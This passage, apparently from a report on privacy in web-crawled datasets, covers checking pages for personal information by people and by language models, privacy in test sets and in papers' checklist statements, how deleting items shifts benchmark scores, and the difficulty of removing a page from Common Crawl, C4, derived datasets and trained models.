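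This assumes that their marks are correct and their mistakes independent. Because people tend to overlook the same things, the true number is probably somewhat higher than two. Users still learn more from this estimate than from a statement that people checked the data by hand. The researcher would need to publish how many pages each person read and marked, how many marked pages they had in common, and how they settled disagreements, so that others could make the estimate.

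### Language models as reviewers

A language model costs far less than a person and does not get tired. Meisenbacher and colleagues gave 13 models the same rating task as their human participants. The models, especially the larger ones, agreed with the average human rating much better than individual people agreed with each other. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for a model with only 150 million parameters, trained to imitate a larger one. Its agreement with the average rating was 0.74, so even a model cheap enough to run on a very large dataset can do this rating task.

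Comparing the models with the average human rating makes them look a little better than they are, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. The small model's agreement with individual people was 0.51, close to the 0.54 between pairs of people. It therefore matches a person's ratings about as well as another ordinary reader does, which is still impressive for its size. But the raters are not the people described in the texts, and they may care less about a disclosure than the person it concerns.

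Models also fail in ways that people rarely do. In Kuo and colleagues' tests on hospital records, the best program, a specialised Microsoft service, found 95% of the personal words. GPT-4 found 92%, but its F1 score fell from 0.95 on general tissue reports to 0.67 on X-ray reports about bones and joints. A small Llama model found 99%, but fewer than 8% of the words it removed were personal, and the rest included diagnoses. A small Gemma model invented parts of patients' medical histories. Current models would very likely do better than these older ones, but it is still safer to ask a model only which pages or words to remove and have an ordinary program remove them, so that the model cannot add anything to the text.

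The French government's chatbot comparison service, described in *compar:IA* (2026), uses a language model to check users' conversations before publication. The service leaves out the whole of any conversation in which the model detects personal information, about 5% of the total. People can report anything the model missed through a public form. The form works best when someone involved is likely to notice the mistake, which is much less likely with scraped web pages.

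Agents, which are models that choose their own next steps, can also look for patterns across a dataset. Šuppa and colleagues gave one a set of search tools and let it read up to 300 Slovak documents in each of three runs. It proposed seven different rules for finding defective pages, and the native speaker's labels supported six. Each run cost less than $3. But in one comparison, the same model did better when it simply read 300 documents whose language the original filter had identified with low confidence. That single run produced four supported rules for $1.03, while no agent run produced more than three.

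The agent was looking for spam and text in the wrong language, so the study does not show how well it would find private pages. Its rules used information such as web addresses and counts of obscene words, which can identify a spam network but not a single private story on an ordinary site. For privacy, an agent would probably be most useful for finding whole sites of personal records, which people could then check by reading a small sample of pages.

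Using models as reviewers can also expose personal information, because a builder who sends pages to a company's online model shares that information with the company. Minamoto and colleagues avoided this by running every model on their own computers, which limited them to models whose weights they could download.

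## How is privacy handled when web pages become a test set?

Developers use an evaluation set to test a model, not to train it. Most evaluation sets are small enough to read in full, so a builder can look for private pages by hand and delete them before release. A private page left in an evaluation set does more damage than one left in a training set, because more people will see it and deleting it later changes the scores of models that researchers have already tested.

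### Why test pages get more exposure

*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) combines eight Danish test sets, including citizenship questions, tweets and news stories. Each set has between 33 and 605 items. At 30 seconds an item, one person could skim all 1,703 in about 14 hours.

*Babbar26 main × genre* (Bournonville, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,111 web pages with labels for page type and main text. The main text averages 11,815 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, so a privacy reviewer reading 18,000 words an hour would need about 120 hours to read all of it. Reading the complete pages, including menus and comments, would take about 600 hours. The reviewer could not safely read only the main text, because the paper's definition of an article's main text excludes readers' comments, which can easily contain personal details.

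Researchers often print individual test items in their papers to show what the test looks like. One example in the Danish paper is a news story about a drink-driving arrest that gives the driver's age and the place of the crash. It doesn't name him, but people in the town could probably work out who he is. Holm and colleagues had checked this set for offensive content and judged its crime-related themes unproblematic, but a story that isn't offensive can still expose someone. An invented story would have shown the format just as well. A printed example also stays in every copy of the paper, even if the builder later deletes the item from the dataset.

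Testing spreads the test items further. Researchers have to send the text to the company when a model runs only on that company's servers. Websites that rank models may also display the items and the models' answers, as the Danish one does.

Researchers usually keep a test set unchanged so that they can compare new models with old ones. A forum post therefore stays in the set after its author has deleted the original. If the set is public, crawlers can copy it, and the post may enter new training data. Test builders already worry about such copying because it can cause contamination, where a model that has trained on the test items gets an inflated score. Holm and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they think it may be smaller for Danish in the short term. Keeping the text off the open web reduces both problems.

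Masking is also harder in a test set, because it can remove what the test is meant to measure. In one of the Danish sets, models have to find names in sentences, and masking the names would leave nothing to find. The builder would have to replace the names with invented ones or delete the item.

### Why papers include privacy statements

Many papers contain a few sentences on licences and personal information because conferences require authors to address these subjects. In language technology, the main conferences belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and share a peer-review system called ACL Rolling Review. According to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, the organisers of the ACL's 2022 North American conference helped to build a checklist into the submission process. Two questions in the current version, ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP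 Research checklist*, account for most of these statements:

- **Licence (B2).** Did the authors discuss "the license or terms for use and / or distribution" of the data, code and models? Authors who scraped a website should give its copyright and terms of service. Those who repackage a dataset should name the original licence as well as their own, and those who use data without consent should justify the legal basis.
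- **Personal information (B4).** Did they discuss how they checked for anything that "names or uniquely identifies individual people", or for offensive content, and how they protected or anonymised it? They should describe the method, such as running a script or reading a sample. If readers could find the people quoted by searching for their words, the authors should discuss the possible harm.

Authors can answer each checklist question "yes" and point to a section of the paper, or "no" and give a reason. A paper won't be rejected for a "no", but it will be rejected without review if its authors systematically give neither sections nor reasons. Since EMNLP 2025, the completed checklist has appeared as an appendix to each accepted paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can therefore compare the answers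 with the paper, but they learn little from a "yes" that points to a vague section.

The wording of B4 also leaves a gap for web pages about people whom only their neighbours or acquaintances would recognise.

For fuller documentation, the checklist links to *Datasheets for Datasets*, in which Gebru and colleagues propose a much longer list of questions for dataset builders. One is whether anyone could identify people by combining the data with other information. Another is whether the builders will keep supporting older versions, which is a problem if an older version contains a page that should not be public.

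### What readers can verify

In the Danish paper, Holm and colleagues list the licence or permission for each of their eight sets. One set has 78 questions from Twitter, with replies, posted under a hashtag that Danes use to ask strangers for advice. The researchers checked this set by hand and removed every example with identifying content. The remaining tweets are public, so anyone can read them and judge the result, but the researchers don't report how many examples they removed or what they counted as identifying. If the tweets keep their original wording, someone could perhaps find an author's account by pasting a tweet into a search engine.

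Two papers about computer code give less detail about privacy. *SolEval* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models write programs for the Ethereum blockchain, using 1,125 samples from nine public code repositories. *RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build complete web services. Both ethics statements report a manual review of all samples and then use the same sentence: "We ensure that none of the samples contain private information or offensive content."

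The papers share their two lead authors, so the repetition is unsurprising and doesn't suggest that they skipped the review. The pairing of private information with offensive content probably comes from question B4. The *SolEval* statement adds that five master's students reviewed the samples under two PhD researchers, while the *RepoGenesis* one mentions only "expert researchers". Neither gives the rules or the number of items removed, so a reader cannot tell whether the review found no problems or found some and fixed them. The *RepoGenesis* statement also says that "residual identifiers" may remain, which contradicts the assurance a few sentences later.

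The same team documented its checks on the quality of the *RepoGenesis* tests much more thoroughly than its privacy review. Three language models scored each test case, and a researcher settled large disagreements in the evaluation part. On a sample of 150 evaluations, agreement rose from 0.032 to 0.69 (where 1 is perfect) after the team clarified the scoring rules. A few similar lines about the privacy review would have been enough. The privacy risk is probably low in both datasets because they contain mostly code, but code comments can include a developer's name or email address.

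*Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method rather than a test set, devotes several paragraphs to licences and personal information but leaves some details unspecified. In the paper's third version, the answer on dataset licences is a choice of three options, one allowing commercial use and another forbidding it, with no dataset named. The passage on filtering offensive text still contains a bracketed instruction to specify the tool and its version. The paper also mentions tracking the number of redacted details but does not give that number.

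The statement looks like a partly completed template. This may only be careless editing, and little harm may follow, since the planned release contains code and item numbers rather than the underlying text. Still, the statement is weak evidence that anyone carried out the steps it describes.

### What a useful report contains

A builder should report how many pages people read, what rules they followed, who they were, how many pages they removed and what they may have missed. For the researcher with 1,000 pages from C4 and the colleague who checks her work, the report could be as short as this:

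> Two of us independently read all 1,000 pages in full, looking for pages that link a recognisable private person to illness, religion, sexual orientation or a criminal record. One of us marked 40 pages and the other 35, including 30 that we both marked. We discussed all 45 marked pages and deleted 40. We did not look anyone up, so we may have missed people whom only acquaintances would recognise. We did not mask names or contact details on the remaining 960 pages. We publish our rules for marking pages with the data.

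Users can learn from the last two sentences which risks remain. A builder who checked only a sample should give its size and explain how they chose it. The report should not list the deleted pages, which are still in C4.

### Four ways to release a test set

| Release | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Everyone tests on the same pages, and anyone can check the privacy review | Anyone can copy private text, including crawlers |
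| Links only | Later users cannot fetch a page that its owner has deleted | Pages change or vanish, so users end up with different tests |
| Annotations only | The publisher spreads no page text | The labels are of little use without the pages |
| Access on request | The publisher knows who has the pages, and crawlers cannot fetch them | Someone has to handle requests, and most outsiders cannot check the data |

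Publishing the full text of a test set is best for comparing models and suits material with little personal information, such as citizenship questions. Publishing only links protects people somewhat better, but links make poor test sets because they break. About a fifth of the links in CommonPool had stopped working after two years.

Publishers sometimes limit a release because of copyright rather than privacy. The owner of two of the Danish sets, which have 50 and 33 reading questions, allowed academic use but not republication, so other researchers have to collect the questions themselves. The paper still prints one item from each set.

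Some annotations can harm privacy. If a builder labelled web addresses with categories such as "medical history" or "criminal record" and published the table, readers could use it to go straight to the pages that most need protection.

Babbar26 publishes its annotations openly and provides the pages on request. Each main-text label is a path through the page's HTML, roughly "the third block inside the second section", and can't be interpreted without the page. Asking the site owners for permission to publish the pages openly would have been slow, because the 1,111 pages come from 1,006 domains.

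Bournonville and colleagues did not try to identify anyone or label personal information. They report discarding 173 of the 1,284 pages they annotated, all for technical reasons: 151 had not loaded properly and 22 had faulty labels. They therefore seem to rely on restricted access instead of a privacy review. This is a reasonable choice for a small team, but everyone with access can still read any personal details the pages contain.

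Anyone can ask for a page's removal, and the team will leave it out of later versions. However, people who cannot open the files will struggle to discover that a page about them is included. A public list of the domains would help site owners check, but people described on the pages might not know which sites mention them.

A builder could also keep the pages entirely private and run other people's models on them. This would expose the pages least, but outsiders would have to trust both the scores and the privacy review.

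### How removing pages changes the scores

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly, a score of 80%, and the builder then deletes 40 sensitive items. The new score depends on how many of those 40 the model had answered correctly:

| Correct answers among the 40 deleted items | New score |
|---|---|
| 40 | 760/960 = 79.2% |
| 32 | 768/960 = 80.0% |
| 20 | 780/960 = 81.3% |
| 0 | 800/960 = 83.3% |

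In general, if a model had *c* correct answers out of *n*, and the builder deletes *d* items of which the model had answered *r* correctly:

new score = (*c* − *r*) / (*n* − *d*)

If the 40 items were a random selection, the model would probably have answered between 27 and 37 of them correctly, and its new score would be between 79.5% and 80.5%. But sensitive pages are not a random selection, because they contain more personal stories than product pages do, and a model may find these easier or harder. A model that refuses to answer questions about a private person's health would get many of the sensitive items wrong, so deleting them would raise its score.

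Deletion can also change which model ranks highest. Suppose a second model answers 790 of the 1,000 items correctly, ten fewer than the first. Of the 40 deleted items, the first model answered 36 correctly and the second 20. After the deletion, the first scores 764/960, or 79.6%, and the second 770/960, or 80.2%. The order reverses because the first model's lead on the deleted items (16) was larger than its lead on the whole test (10).

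Deleting one item from a small test set can noticeably change a model's score. The smallest Danish set has 33 items, so a model that answers 26 correctly scores 78.8%. Deleting one item would change the score to 78.1% if the model had answered it correctly, or 81.3% if it had not.

Dead links cause the same problem on a larger scale. If a test of 1,000 pages were released only as links and lost pages at the rate CommonPool did, 214 would be missing, and the model with 800 correct answers could score anywhere from 74.6% to 100% on the remaining 786.

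In some rankings, a model's result also depends on other models' scores. Holm and colleagues give the best model in each of the eight Danish sets 100 points, the worst 0 and the others a value in between, then average the points across the sets. Suppose the best model in one set scores 90%, the worst 40% and a third 65%, which earns the third model 50 points. If a deletion raises the best model's score to 92% and leaves the other two unchanged, the third model drops to 48 points.

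### Versions and rescoring

A builder who deletes pages should publish the new set under a new version number. Researchers should report the version and the number of items with every score, as ACL Rolling Review recommends. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable, even if only a few pages have changed.

Page counts are easy to confuse when dataset versions aren't clearly labelled. Bournonville and colleagues mostly describe Babbar26 as having 1,111 pages, but one list in their paper gives 1,133. That is how many pages remained before they discarded 22 with faulty labels, so the larger number probably comes from an earlier draft of the dataset.

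Researchers can often correct old scores without running the models again if they have a record of each item's number and whether each model answered it correctly. They remove the rows for the 40 deleted items and recalculate the scores from the rest. This doesn't require the text of the pages, so they can delete that text. Models' full answers need more care because they may quote or summarise a private page. Researchers should delete the answers to removed items too, including any shown on a results website.

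If researchers saved only the total of 800 correct answers, they have to test the model again on the 960 remaining items. This may be impossible if a company has withdrawn the model, in which case they can report only that its score on the new version would be between 79.2% and 83.3%.

The builder could instead replace the 40 deleted pages with new ones. This keeps the test at 1,000 items, but researchers would have to run every older model on the new pages, which have no recorded answers. Some test builders accept this extra work. LiveBench, one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues use, adds new questions every month to limit contamination. A builder who updates a test regularly can remove private pages in the next update.

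Old scores can stay in published papers as results on the old version. The builder can keep a public record of that version's size and scores without continuing to distribute its pages.

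## Can a page be taken out after a dataset has been released?

A page can be taken out of a released dataset, but only from one copy at a time. Suppose Jane Roe regrets her forum post about her HIV treatment. Common Crawl copied the post in April 2019, it passed C4's filters, and developers have since trained models on it. Jane would have to ask the holder of each copy separately:

| Copy | Who can act | How Jane can ask | What survives |
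|---|---|---|---|
| The forum page | The forum's owner | Through the forum | Every copy already made |
| Common Crawl's archive | Common Crawl | By email, with the page's full address | Probably the post itself, hidden from search |
| C4 | Ai2 | By email to Ai2's legal department | Older versions and users' downloads |
| Datasets derived from C4 | Each publisher | By a form, by email or not at all | Any dataset she does not find |
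| Trained models | Each developer | By a form, at some companies | Whatever the model has memorised |

### Learning that the page is there

Jane knows that she wrote the post, but a woman whose brother once asked a forum for advice about her drinking may not know that the page exists. If she doesn't, she cannot ask anyone to remove it.

Even someone who knows about a page may lack the details needed to have it removed. Common Crawl requires the full address of every page in a request, and its index can be searched by address but not by a person's name. For C4, the *Washington Post*'s search tool covered only whole sites, not individual pages, and Dodge and colleagues' full-text search is no longer online. Anyone can still download C4 and search it, but few people would know how to handle 305 GB of compressed files.

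Jane's post may also be under an address she would not expect. If another site had copied it, C4's removal of duplicates may have kept that site's copy and dropped the forum's.

A better search tool would help Jane, but it would also help an employer or former partner who typed in her name. The same concern arose with LAION-5B, a 2022 dataset of five billion image links and captions from the non-profit LAION. Its makers pointed to a tool for searching the images by text, and argued that people could use it to find pictures of themselves and ask for them to be removed. Hong and colleagues object that people could also use it to gather information about others. The public search site has since gone offline. People can still run the code locally, but most of those in the pictures lack the technical skill to set it up.

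A publisher could reduce the risk by accepting only searches for email addresses and sending the results to the address searched for. Jane would then learn about pages that contain her email address, and nobody else could look her up that way. Pages that give only her name would need a different check, because many people share a name and she would have to prove which of them she is.

### The forum and Common Crawl's archive

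Changes to the forum do not alter a crawl from 2019, but they can stop later crawls from copying Jane's post there. The forum can delete the post or, if the owner wants to keep the thread for members, add two lines to robots.txt, which are enough to keep out CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.

For older crawls, Jane can email Common Crawl to ask for removal. This is normally free, but she may have to prove her identity. Common Crawl may refuse requests that are unreasonably repetitive, require disproportionate technical effort, endanger other people's privacy or are extremely impractical, such as those concerning backups. It may also keep personal data for "legitimate business purposes". These grounds are so broad that Jane cannot predict whether it will agree.

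Even if Common Crawl agrees to Jane's request, it may not delete the post. According to its *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Common Crawl does not edit its archive files, which use the standard WARC format, after publication because that would break their integrity. When a publisher asks it to remove pages, it leaves their addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its search tools. It would presumably treat Jane's request the same way.

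Hiding the address would give her some protection. The index gives a page's exact location in the archive, and without it a curious acquaintance would have to search about 20 TB of text from that month alone. But people who build training datasets usually process the files in bulk, so they would still get her post. Someone who ran C4's public code on the April 2019 crawl could put the post back into a new copy of C4, even if Ai2 had deleted it from its own.

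Jane would also find it hard to check the result. A search that returns "no captures" may mean only that the index no longer lists the page. Common Crawl warns that its search tools are not meant to confirm removals.

### The dispute over removal from Common Crawl

News publishers have tested this procedure harder than anyone else. Their complaints are about copyright, but their articles are in the same archive files as Jane's post.

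In July 2023, the *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, and that November a *Times* spokesperson said it had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for media companies, made a similar request in July 2024. According to the Rights Alliance's *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses' content* (2024), Common Crawl stopped crawling the companies' sites and agreed to review its existing datasets. According to PPC Land, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote in December 2024 that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers were told that 50%, then 70%, then 80% of their content had been removed.

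In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published its Opt-Out Registry, a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received. It explained that many users of its data did not know about these requests.

On 4 November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that many *Times* articles and material from the Danish publishers were still in the archive. Its reporter, Alex Reisner, cited file logs that showed no changes to the archived content since 2016. The magazine wrote that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers.

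Common Crawl denied this the same day. It said it had responded to every request and made the changes "to the extent technically possible", and had never described the work as instantaneous or complete. Its director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner that it was making an earnest effort but that the file format was "meant to be immutable. You can't delete anything from it." The *Times* was less critical than the magazine, saying it understood that Common Crawl had deleted most *Times* content and was still working on the rest.

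The lawyer's letter reporting that half the content had been removed is hard to reconcile with a format from which nothing can be deleted. Perhaps "removed" meant hidden from the search tools, and the lawyer may not have intended to deceive anyone. But a publisher would naturally read the word as "deleted", and Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where the percentages came from.

The technical explanation is also only partly convincing. Common Crawl controls its own storage and could replace a file there, so "immutable" describes a rule of archiving more than a physical limit. There are still reasons to limit deletion. Researchers need to know that a crawl from 2019 still contains what the crawler found that year, and replacing files across an archive of more than 10 petabytes would be a lot of work for a small team.

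#### The letters of 2026

The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, wrote to Common Crawl on 29 April 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). It wrote on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the Alliance demands that Common Crawl remove articles from the archive when a publisher asks, prohibit the use of its data for AI, and add a warning to the registry that unauthorised use of the listed content breaches its terms.

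A second trade body, Digital Content Next, then sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the group claimed Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed compliance, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it. The group's lawyers were considering whether such statements were legally actionable misrepresentations. They also argued that copyright owners should not have to opt out at all.

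Skrenta declined to comment on that letter. In *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026), sent to Common Crawl's mailing list on 7 June, he wrote that the organisation was still refining the registry and was helping to develop open standards that let site owners state how others may use their content. Such standards would help more with future crawls than with old ones.

No public lawsuit or settlement seems to have followed by early December 2026. Common Crawl still links to the registry, now called the "Opt-Out Ledger", from its website and continues to release new crawls. According to its September guide, Common Crawl has also hosted parts of the archive on Hugging Face since April, so a full deletion may now have to cover two hosts.

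Another project has made silent changes to the archive easier to detect. Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) describes computing fingerprints for an index of all 339 billion page captures and recording them through the Bitcoin blockchain. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that changes if the underlying data changes. The project aimed to expose forgeries, but legitimate deletions also change the data and so could be detected in the same way.

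Each fingerprint covers a block of up to 3,000 index entries. If Common Crawl deleted Jane's entry, the block would no longer match its fingerprint, and nobody could use the altered block to verify the remaining entries. To verify them, someone would have to keep the original block, including Jane's entry. Common Crawl can still delete her post, but each deletion now makes the archive slightly harder to use as evidence.

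#### What the dispute means for Jane

After more than two years, the *New York Times*, with lawyers and a large public profile, could say only that most of its articles were gone. Jane has far less influence. Her request concerns only one page, but that does not help if Common Crawl will not edit the files at all.

In one respect, though, Common Crawl's usual remedy of hiding addresses in an index suits Jane better than it suits a newspaper. Publishers object mainly to AI companies copying the archive in bulk, which the remedy does little to stop. Jane may worry more about someone she knows looking up the old forum page, which is easier to prevent.

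Skrenta told *The Atlantic* that publishers shouldn't have put their content on the internet if they didn't want it there. Newspapers choose to publish their articles, but the woman whose brother wrote about her drinking didn't choose to put that information online, so the argument doesn't apply to her.

### C4 and the datasets made from it

C4 would be much easier to edit than Common Crawl's archive. A Hugging Face loading script lists 1,024 files for the English training set, so each holds about 356,000 pages and takes up roughly 300 MB. To delete Jane's post, Ai2 would have to rewrite one of these files. It would also have to find the post in the two less filtered English versions, which contain both the pages that C4's later filters kept and those they removed.

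Jane could write to Ai2's legal department, which Ai2's *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists as the contact for deletion requests. The notice takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also names representatives in Dublin and the UK. EU law may give Jane a right to have her data erased. However, the notice concerns data that Ai2 collects in connection with its websites and services, and does not mention C4 or crawled text, so it is unclear whether Ai2 would treat her request as covered.

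Ai2 seems not to have changed the main English files for years. In a file history that runs to about the end of 2023, their last change is a correction to line endings, which Hugging Face dates to 11 March 2021. The history does not show whether anyone had asked for a page to be removed.

If Ai2 corrected C4, users would not automatically get the corrected version. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a dataset, and the old loading script for C4 fetches a specific version that Hugging Face dates to 14 June 2021. Anyone still using the script would download Jane's post even after Ai2 had removed it from the current version. Hugging Face has marked the script for deletion, but users can also request an old version directly. Ai2 would therefore have to withdraw the old versions too, which would break any experiment that depends on them.

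Ai2 cannot delete copies of C4 that people have already downloaded, and the ODC-By licence lets them keep using those copies. The Rights Alliance counted almost 200,000 downloads of C4 from Hugging Face in July and August 2024, though this overstates the number of users because one program may download the same dataset many times.

Some of them have built new datasets, such as Soldaini and colleagues' Dolma, which includes C4. Dolma's original 2023 card linked to a form on which people could report documents containing personal information about them. The form gave Jane a clearer procedure than C4's own card seems to provide. A successful request would remove her post from Dolma, but not from C4 or the other datasets built on it.

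Other procedures exclude many of the people who need them. HPLT (2023), a collection of web text in many languages, has a notice-and-takedown policy under which complainants identify the copyrighted work they own. Jane could probably use this policy because she wrote her post, but the woman with the drinking problem could not, because her brother owns the copyright in the post about her.

When one person publishes a dataset, whether posts are removed can depend on that person's attitude. On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, who works at Hugging Face, uploaded a million public posts from the social network Bluesky. He withdrew them the next day after a backlash and apologised, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). A user of another Bluesky dataset's discussion pages asked its publisher, in a thread called *Opt-out form?*, to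 let people remove their posts. One reply told people not to post their lives online. In a second thread, *please remove my data*, commenters rejected a deletion request because the posts were public. These commenters were not necessarily speaking for the publisher, but the person who asked had to discuss an embarrassing post in front of strangers.

### Trained models

Deleting Jane's post from C4 does not change a model that has already trained on it. The developer could train a new model without the post, but doing this for each request is far too expensive. The developer could instead try to stop the existing model from outputting what it has memorised.

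OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that people in places with suitable privacy laws may ask the company to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, for example because it is inaccurate, excessive or no longer relevant. Because the request concerns only the answers, OpenAI doesn't have to find the page the information came from in its training data or retrain the model.

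A filter can work for a service that runs on the developer's own computers. It works poorly for models that anyone can download, such as Google's T5. Google could add a filter to its own copy, but someone running another copy could leave it out.

### LAION-5B and the case for links

Hong and colleagues describe a woman who found photographs from her medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the photographs was responsible, because LAION's team "are not hosting any of these images".

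The reply was partly right. LAION-5B consists of captions and links, so only the website could delete the photographs for everyone. But LAION could have deleted the links so that its dataset no longer led new users to the photographs.

LAION later did this for other images. It withdrew the whole dataset in December 2023, after the researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse material among the linked images. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the detected material. A publisher of links can therefore remove individual entries, though this took LAION eight months. The re-release could not change copies people had downloaded before the withdrawal, or models already trained on parts of LAION-5B, such as Stable Diffusion.

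Two Hugging Face users, neither speaking for LAION, disagree about its duties in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion about Re-LAION. One compares the dataset to Wikipedia's historical copies and argues that people usually cannot have their details removed from such archives. The other replies that LAION acknowledges on its own website that it has obligations under the GDPR.

Links have a real advantage over text when someone deletes the original:

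| After the original is deleted | Dataset of links | Dataset of text |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Get a dead link, but still get the caption | Get the complete page |
| Earlier users | Keep any images they downloaded | Keep the complete page |
| What the publisher must do | Nothing for the image, but delete the caption | Rewrite the file and withdraw old versions |

Many of CommonPool's links are dead, so later users cannot download those images. Most of these deletions probably had nothing to do with privacy. A person who wants her photographs removed still depends on the website. If the site refuses to delete them, or nobody answers its email, the links continue to work.

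The links must also lead to the live web. Google's researchers released only the code for building C4, but this does not protect Jane in the same way, because the code reads Common Crawl's stored pages rather than the original sites.

Releasing a text dataset as links to live pages would protect people better than C4 does now. But each user would have to fetch hundreds of millions of pages, and different users would end up with different data, as happens with test sets released as links. Large text datasets will probably keep including the text itself, so their publishers need another way to pass on deletions.

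### Removal lists, versions and notices

A removal list is a file of web addresses that every derived dataset should leave out. Someone who has C4 could apply such a list in one pass, since each record includes its address. The closest existing example is Common Crawl's registry, which was meant to alert downstream users. But it mainly lists publishers' websites, and no maintainer of a major derived dataset appears to have announced applying it. The warning that the News/Media Alliance wants would put more pressure on users to apply it.

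A list of personal pages is riskier to publish than a list of newspapers, because it would direct readers to the pages that people most want to hide. Publishing fingerprints of the addresses instead would conceal them from anyone who doesn't have the dataset. But someone with C4 could compute the fingerprints of all 365 million addresses and see which ones are on the list. Comparing two versions of a dataset, such as LAION-5B and Re-LAION-5B, also reveals which pages were removed.

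One partial solution is to delete other pages at the same time. If Ai2 removed 99 similar pages for each page that someone asked it to delete, 1,000 requests would remove 100,000 pages from C4, or 0.03% of the total. Someone looking for the deleted pages could still read all 100,000, but would not know which people had asked. If the extra pages came from the same forums, the people who wrote them would gain some protection too.

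Version numbers would let users check whether they have the latest deletions. A publisher could release corrections every few months, and users would replace only the files that had changed. For C4, after a single deletion, users would download about 300 MB again instead of 305 GB. Researchers who need the old version to repeat an experiment could apply for access to it.

The publisher also has to tell users that a new version exists. In 2023, anyone who wanted Dolma had to give a name, an organisation and an email address, and agree that Ai2 could use them for legal notices. This gave Ai2 a way to send deletion notices, although it doesn't seem to have announced any. In April 2024 Ai2 moved Dolma to the ODC-By licence to suit the many uses that researchers had found for it (Ai2, *Making a switch*, 2024). ODC-By lets people pass copies on, so even a complete list of direct downloaders would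 miss some users.

The Stack, a large dataset of computer code, comes closest to combining these measures. Programmers can check whether it includes their code and ask for its removal, its makers publish new versions without the removed code, and its terms require users to move to the latest usable version. This works partly because code has a known owner with an account on the site it came from. A publisher has no comparable way to verify who is asking for the removal of a forum post about someone's sister. The arrangement is also limited because Dolma contains its own copy of The Stack, so a programmer whose code was removed from The Stack after that copy was made would have to ask for its removal from Dolma as well.
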